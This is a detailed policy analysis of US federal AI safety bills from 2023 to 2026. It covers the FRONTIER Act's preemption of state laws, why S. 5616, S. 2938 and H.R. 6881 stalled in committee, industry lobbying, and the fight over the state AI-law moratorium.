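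The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. This ban is narrower than the June draft's freeze on laws about model development, but it has no end date. It also protects more developers than the bill regulates, because it applies to anyone who builds an AI model, with no minimum compute. For example, a new state law could not require developers of models trained with 10^25 operations to disclose their tests for weapons risks, even though those developers would have no federal duties.

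### Reactions and the November rewrite

Preemption drew the strongest opposition. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the June draft's three-year freeze, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court. One signatory, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) attributes the three-year clause to the "Frontier AI Act", but it comes from the June draft. Fiefia's objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because its preemption is permanent.

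Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. A safety group objected instead that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. That is a fair point about AI law in general but a weak one about these rules, since few small businesses train models with 10^26 operations. The group's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One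 AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

Trahan moved towards the opponents of preemption after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum and let states keep more protective laws. The bill would also let officials order companies to correct inadequate safeguards, which is close to what Fathom had requested. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

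A federal floor would require a way to decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours. But California requires a safety framework from a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years, and the federal bill as introduced does not. If a court compared the laws rule by rule, companies would have to follow parts of both. That would protect the public better than a ceiling, but it would not create the single standard Schruers wants.

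Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees, both on 23 July. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has a separate, broader proposal for a national AI framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

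By 29 November, Trahan had not released the text of her new version, so she will probably have to introduce it in the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Ted Lieu of California, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would also set a federal floor.

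## Why none of the proposals advanced

Congress never voted on any of the proposals of 2023 to 2025, either in committee or on the floor. Most were not bills, and the three that were got no further than referral to a committee. The lack of votes makes their failure hard to explain, because members often say why they oppose a bill when they have to vote on it. A few causes are documented, such as the date a bill expired. Most of the others are inferences from what happened to similar bills and what people said about other proposals.

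### The procedural record

| Proposal | Introduced | Committee | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | No | None | Subcommittee hearing on AI legislation, 12 September 2023 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 6881) | 22 December 2023 | House Energy and Commerce | Referral |
| Center for AI Policy drafts, 2024 and 2025 | No | None | Publication |
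| Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework, April 2024 | No | None | Rewritten as S. 5616 |
| S. 5616 | 19 December 2024 | Senate Commerce | Referral |
| S. 2938 | 29 September 2025 | Senate Commerce | Referral |

The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists no action on S. 5616, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, after its introduction. LegisLetter still showed referral as the last step for S. 2938 in June 2026, and Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on the bill that September.

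No bill introduced in Congress contained graduated compute tiers. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft was the most complete version of the idea, but no member introduced it. *AI Policy Weekly #77* (Kraus) lists the bipartisan bills the group had endorsed that never passed, and separately mentions the group's own model legislation as something it had published. Congress therefore never formally rejected graduated tiers, because the proposals failed to find a sponsor.

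### Two weeks for S. 5616

Timing is enough to explain why S. 5616 did not become law. Its sponsors introduced it 15 days before the 118th Congress ended, with Christmas in between. They could not attach it to the annual defence bill, because the Senate had passed that bill the day before they introduced S. 5616. Romney, the lead sponsor, retired from the Senate when that Congress ended.

The sponsors must have known all this. In the statements FedScoop quoted, Romney and Hassan defended the bill's aims and did not discuss its chances. Romney said he and his colleagues had "spent the last several months" turning their framework into legislation. The most likely explanation for the date is that they wanted to leave a finished text for the next Congress, but this is a guess.

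If that was the plan, it did not work. Reed, Moran, King and Hassan all kept their seats and could have reintroduced the bill in January 2025 with a new lead sponsor, but none of them appears to have done so. The bill expired because it was introduced late, but that does not explain why nobody revived it.

Late introduction also does not explain why the other two bills failed to advance. H.R. 6881 was introduced slightly more than a year before the end of its Congress, and S. 2938 15 months before the end of its own.

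A broader explanation is that Congress was slow on everything. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, wrote in May 2025 that "almost nothing passed" in the 118th Congress. He blamed wars, fights over the House leadership, the budget and the presidential election. Those distractions had also held up bills that almost nobody opposed, such as funding for NIST to write voluntary standards. As a lobbyist whose bills had failed, he had some reason to blame timing, but the delays to those milder bills support his account.

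Green-Lowe also thought supporters of AI safety laws had missed their best chance. In spring 2023, warnings from Altman and others alarmed Congress, but the movement had no draft law and no network of advocates to promote one. The Center for AI Policy announced its first draft in April 2024, almost eleven months after Altman's testimony. The Senate's leaders were no faster. In the Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere*, Green-Lowe complained that a year of "listening sessions" had produced no draft legislation.

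### Two bills that reached the Senate calendar

The Senate Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills on 31 July 2024, less than five months before it received S. 5616. Two of them got much further than S. 5616 but still failed, which helps show how much the compute threshold mattered.

The first was the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 4178), which would have given the AI Safety Institute at NIST a permanent basis in law. The institute would have created standards and guidelines, which Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) describes as voluntary. Transformer reported that the bill would also have set up facilities with the national laboratories to evaluate models, and that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed it.

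The second was S. 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). As introduced, it regulated AI systems according to their use, much as IBM's Christina Montgomery had recommended at the May 2023 hearing. A "high-impact" system was one developed to make decisions about people's access to housing, jobs, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. A "critical-impact" system was one used in areas such as criminal justice or the running of critical infrastructure. Both definitions also required a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety. The bill provided for transparency reports on high-impact systems, and for risk assessments and certification of critical-impact ones. Its definitions did not mention training compute. (The committee later replaced this text with an amended version.)

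| | S. 4178 | S. 3312 | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 18 April 2024 | 15 November 2023 | 19 December 2024 |
| Sponsors | Nine, led by the committee's chair | Eight, led by John Thune | Five, led by a retiring senator |
| Main approach | Voluntary standards and research | Duties based on use (as introduced) | Review above 10^26 operations, with possible prohibition |
| Committee approval | 31 July 2024 | 31 July 2024 | None |
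| Last step | Senate calendar, 18 December 2024 | Senate calendar, 18 December 2024 | Referral, 19 December 2024 |

S. 4178 had almost every advantage that S. 5616 lacked. Its lead sponsor, Washington Democrat Maria Cantwell, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. Its other sponsors included Majority Leader Schumer and four Republicans (GovInfo, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, 2024). The committee passed the bill by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Of S. 5616's five sponsors, only Moran sat on the committee, although FedScoop described all five as members.

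Even so, S. 4178 stalled. Lawyers at DLA Piper (2024) noted that the committee had already pulled it from a markup in May, and that by August the Senate had little time left before the elections. They thought parts of the committee's bills might still pass as amendments to the annual defence bill. Cantwell reported S. 4178 to the full Senate on 18 December, 20 weeks after the committee's vote. FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* shows that it went onto the Senate's calendar that day, with no further action. By then it had about as much time left in that Congress as S. 5616 did.

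Federal AI bills without a compute threshold also failed in 2024. One had voluntary standards, powerful sponsors and the industry's support, and another regulated AI by its use. Their failure weakens the argument that S. 5616 failed because of its threshold.

But the comparison can't show that the threshold was harmless, because S. 5616 also differed from the other two in its date, its sponsors and its power to prohibit a model. The committee never considered S. 5616. If its sponsors had introduced it in April 2024, the committee might have rejected it because of the threshold or because companies disliked the review, or might have passed it along with the rest.

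At the same markup on 31 July 2024, the committee also approved the Take It Down Act (Axios, 2024), which requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including ones made with AI. It too expired with the 118th Congress, but Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, its lead sponsor, reintroduced it, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Its passage shows that neither expiring with that Congress nor placing binding duties on technology companies was enough by itself to stop a bill. Cruz was also the new committee chair, the new administration supported the bill, and it dealt with a harm that voters already understood.

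### Cruz and the Commerce Committee

Cruz was the committee's senior Republican in 2024 and became its chair in January 2025. As chair, he had a large say in whether S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would get a hearing.

The day before the July 2024 markup, Axios (2024) reported that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, including one to replace the text of S. 4178. He offered another to rescind Biden's AI executive order, but the committee blocked that amendment by 14 votes to 12 along party lines. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) reports that Cantwell chided him for offering it, because none of the bills before the committee contained the order. Cruz claimed that S. 4178 and several of the other bills were meant to expand the order. According to MeriTalk, he said that S. 4178 "codifies a radical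 AI Safety Institute".

Senator Cruz called the institute radical, even though it would have written voluntary guidelines. He was therefore unlikely to support an office that could prohibit a model.

Transformer reported that the committee adopted several of his amendments to S. 4178, including one that would have had the president stop federal agencies from advising that AI systems be "designed in an equitable way". This suggests that part of the Republican objection was to the Biden administration's work on bias rather than to safety testing. Other Republicans were more willing to support AI bills. The CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing, passed by 19 votes to 7, so at least five Republicans must have voted for it.

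As committee chair, Cruz had his own plan for AI. The *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, describes it as a framework to strengthen American leadership. The plan's first bill, the SANDBOX Act, would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules. Cruz introduced it in September 2025. That same month, his committee received S. 2938, which would place new duties on many of the same companies.

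It is plausible that Cruz held up S. 2938, but the evidence is circumstantial. His recorded objections are to Biden's order and S. 4178, and committee chairs leave most bills without a hearing whether or not they dislike them. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that, as a subcommittee chair, she might have enough influence to get the bill considered. Six months later, the bill's sponsors were still asking for a vote.

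The argument is weaker for 2024, when Democrats held the chair. Cruz could delay a markup with amendments but not prevent one. Control of the committee also does not explain why H.R. 6881 failed to advance, because that bill was in a House committee. The House committee had a Republican majority and the bill had only Democratic sponsors, which alone would have made a hearing unlikely, whatever threshold it used.

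### The 2024 election

President Trump's victory changed the aims of federal AI policy. Senate Republicans had signalled in July that they wanted Biden's order revoked, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. A month later, Fortune (2025) quoted Green-Lowe as saying that reported staff cuts at the AI Safety Institute would, "if confirmed", severely damage the government's ability to study AI risks. S. 5616 had relied on the institute to advise developers. A senator reviving the bill in 2025 would have been asking the administration to expand work that it appeared to be cutting.

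S. 5616 expired on 3 January, before Trump took office on 20 January, so the new administration did not stop it. The election result may have discouraged the sponsors from trying again, which would fit the dates, but none of the four who stayed in the Senate is on record giving that reason.

Some Republicans still supported AI safety laws after the election. Hawley wrote S. 2938, the strictest testing bill of the period, under a Republican president, and told Raw Story in 2026 that "there needs to be legislation on this". By then the mood in Congress had begun to change. IAPP (2026), the publication of an association of privacy professionals, reported growing resistance to the laissez-faire approach of early 2025. It described catastrophic risks from foundation models as one of the few AI governance subjects to gain support in 2026. Even with this change in mood, S. 2938 did not advance.

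### Industry and open-source opposition

The industry was divided on licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed it, but companies and researchers working on open models objected. Axios (2024) reported in February that they saw Altman's support for licences as a "red flag" because they thought a licence would shut out many developers. They also complained that companies with closed models had had too much influence on the debate. In May, after the Senate working group published its roadmap, Axios (2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator were visiting lawmakers' offices more often to counter that influence.

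Both Senate bills came after this campaign, and neither required a licence. The four senators replaced their proposed licence with a pre-deployment review, and Hawley and Blumenthal replaced theirs with compulsory testing. Opposition to licensing may well have influenced these changes, although the sponsors did not say so when they introduced the bills. It cannot directly explain why S. 5616 and S. 2938 stalled, because the senators had already dropped the licence.

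Companies could have opposed the milder versions too. Chemical Facility Security News predicted that industry opposition might stop S. 2938, but it did not report actual lobbying. Companies barely had time to campaign against S. 5616.

Spending on AI lobbying is large but hard to connect to particular bills. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) puts it at a record $130 million in 2025. That total covers every issue the companies lobbied on, which could include chip exports, data centres, copyright and government contracts.

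Spending on elections came later still. Sludge (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future, a political group funded largely by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had $125 million. Its affiliates had spent more than $5.1 million on federal races. Their targets included Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill, though most of the advertisements did not mention AI. Meta had set aside $65 million and Anthropic $20 million, but Anthropic's money went to a group that supports AI safety rules.

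Money on this scale could make a member of Congress hesitate to cosponsor a bill like S. 2938, but it cannot have affected the fate of S. 5616 or H.R. 6881, which had expired a year earlier.

Access to policymakers may matter more than money. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that the firm is now regularly the first outside call for top White House officials and senior Republican aides considering AI policy. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Craig Albright of The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said his group was "pushing on an open door" because members of Congress wanted to learn about AI. If companies are explaining the technology to the people who will regulate it, they can influence a bill before anyone writes it, and that influence would leave very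 little evidence in the bill's history.

When the companies disliked a bill, they also had an easier task than its supporters, because a bill dies in Congress unless many people act on it. The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* adds that delay suits companies because they expect to negotiate a weaker law later. But their power had limits. They endorsed S. 4178, which did not become law, and in July 2025 two of the largest lost the vote they cared about most.

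### Constitutional and technical objections

Will Duffield objected that the permits in the Center for AI Policy's draft amounted to prior restraint. S. 5616 and S. 2938 would have raised a similar question for open models. The power to prohibit deployment in S. 5616 could have stopped a developer from publishing its model's weights, and S. 2938 would have banned developers from releasing a model without taking part in the bill's tests.

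The prior-restraint objection is the least supported explanation for inaction in committee. It could have made a committee's lawyers wary, but no committee formally rejected any of these proposals, so it was never the stated reason for a rejection. A court could not have ruled on the objection before one of the proposals became law, and Congress regularly passes laws whose constitutionality people dispute and leaves the courts to decide.

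Doubts about compute as a measure are better documented. In early 2024, Ben Horowitz was already attacking the executive order for measuring models by computing operations, and the Senate working group preferred to regulate by capability. A senator who accepted these criticisms had a reason to avoid any bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

The proposals' history counts against this explanation. H.R. 6881 based its threshold on users rather than operations and got no further than S. 5616. Hawley and Blumenthal used no compute figure in 2023 but added one in 2025, after two years of criticism of compute as a measure. They also left out the capability condition that would have answered part of that criticism. California and New York put the same figure, 10^26 operations, into law. Legislators who wanted to regulate frontier models seem to have found it acceptable as a starting point,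 and those who opposed regulation had other reasons.

### Few supporters and little money

S. 2938 had two cosponsors by mid-2026, and H.R. 6881 had support from only one party. Green-Lowe wrote that most congressional offices will support a bill only if they think it has a good chance of passing, so they often ask what other groups think of it. A bill with few backers therefore has trouble attracting more.

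A bill can clear committee with few sponsors, though. S. 3312 had only eight, three more than S. 5616, and the committee approved it. Its sponsors included several committee members and Thune, who became majority leader in 2025.

Green-Lowe's account of his group's meetings is more telling. When his staff brought up a ban or a pause on superintelligence research, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. Offices were more receptive to compulsory audits, and some invited the group to edit their bills. Even so, he thought any binding requirement on American developers was at the very edge of what Congress would seriously consider. Green-Lowe has a cause to promote, but his is one of the few first-hand accounts of how congressional staff reacted, and it goes against his interest in presenting the group as successful. It suggests that the obstacle was the binding duty rather than the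 criteria for which models a bill covered.

The Center for AI Policy was a small group working against this reluctance. Four volunteers without political experience started it in June 2023, and it did not have a full team of ten until January 2025. It had two lobbyists to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. The group still held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Three offices accepted its edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed.

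By May 2025 it was almost out of money. It had about $150,000 in cash, and Green-Lowe put its minimum budget at $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month. Meta alone had spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, 15 times that annual budget. Funders who had supported the group in 2024 after short calls turned it down in 2025. Some told Green-Lowe that other projects looked more promising, while others said politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer.

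The appeal did not raise enough, and the group soon announced in its newsletter that it was closing for lack of funding. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, by a former employee, also describes problems within the group. It had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them, its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. The writer also blames funders for setting too high a standard for advocacy, which received less than 3 per cent of the money spent on AI safety. Funders worried that clumsy lobbying could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in bad rules.

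The Center for AI Policy closed because it ran out of money, which is well documented. It is much less certain whether a richer group would have found a sponsor for the center's draft. The center closed after S. 5616 had expired, so its closure did not cause that bill's failure, but it left S. 2938 without one of the few groups in Washington that lobbied openly for binding federal safety rules. Other organisations, including MIRI, supported S. 2938, but the former staff member knew of no other advocacy group still developing a full licensing law.

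AI's low priority in Congress also limited what lobbying money could achieve. The same writer cites Green-Lowe's estimate that an average staff member has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. More lobbyists could have claimed a larger share of that time, but they could not have added much to it without public pressure or a serious accident. Green-Lowe expected that one of these would have to come first.

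### The fight over state laws

In 2025 the main argument in Congress about AI was over preemption. House and Senate Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that year's tax and spending bill. The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Two of the president's technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also supported it.

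Inside Privacy reported that legislators in all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Blackburn objected that its original text would weaken state laws on children's safety and privacy. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years. Caitlin Andrews of the IAPP reported that the compromise would also have exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses.

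Blackburn abandoned the deal during the overnight voting session and joined Cantwell on an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, which the Senate adopted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. Cantwell argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that Congress could not "just run over good state consumer protection laws". She also said the vote would let senators work together on a national framework.

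A senator could support the amendment to protect state laws on deepfakes or robocalls and still oppose any federal duty on frontier developers, so the vote does not show support for federal safety rules. It does show that the companies and the White House together could not get whatever they wanted from a Republican Senate. That counts against the idea that industry influence alone decided what happened to AI bills, although stopping a bill in committee takes far less influence than winning a floor vote.

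President Trump returned to state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot by itself override a state's law, so he also told his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. In March 2026 the White House urged lawmakers to pass a preemption law (Insurance Journal, 2026).

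The effort to preempt state AI laws could have sidelined S. 2938. The two competed for the same committee's attention, and the White House wanted fewer rules for developers. However, the White House order dealt with state laws and did not target S. 2938. Preemption also cannot explain the earlier failures, since the moratorium came after S. 5616 and H.R. 6881 had expired.

The dispute over preemption may even have helped the case for compute thresholds. A proposal that only cancelled state rules had lost by 98 votes, so supporters of preemption needed to offer federal rules in return. The House drafts of 2026 did so by placing duties on developers who trained models above 10^26 operations. When the first draft appeared in June, the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, praised it and called for a national standard. Public Citizen, a consumer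 group, objected that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that had "repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections".
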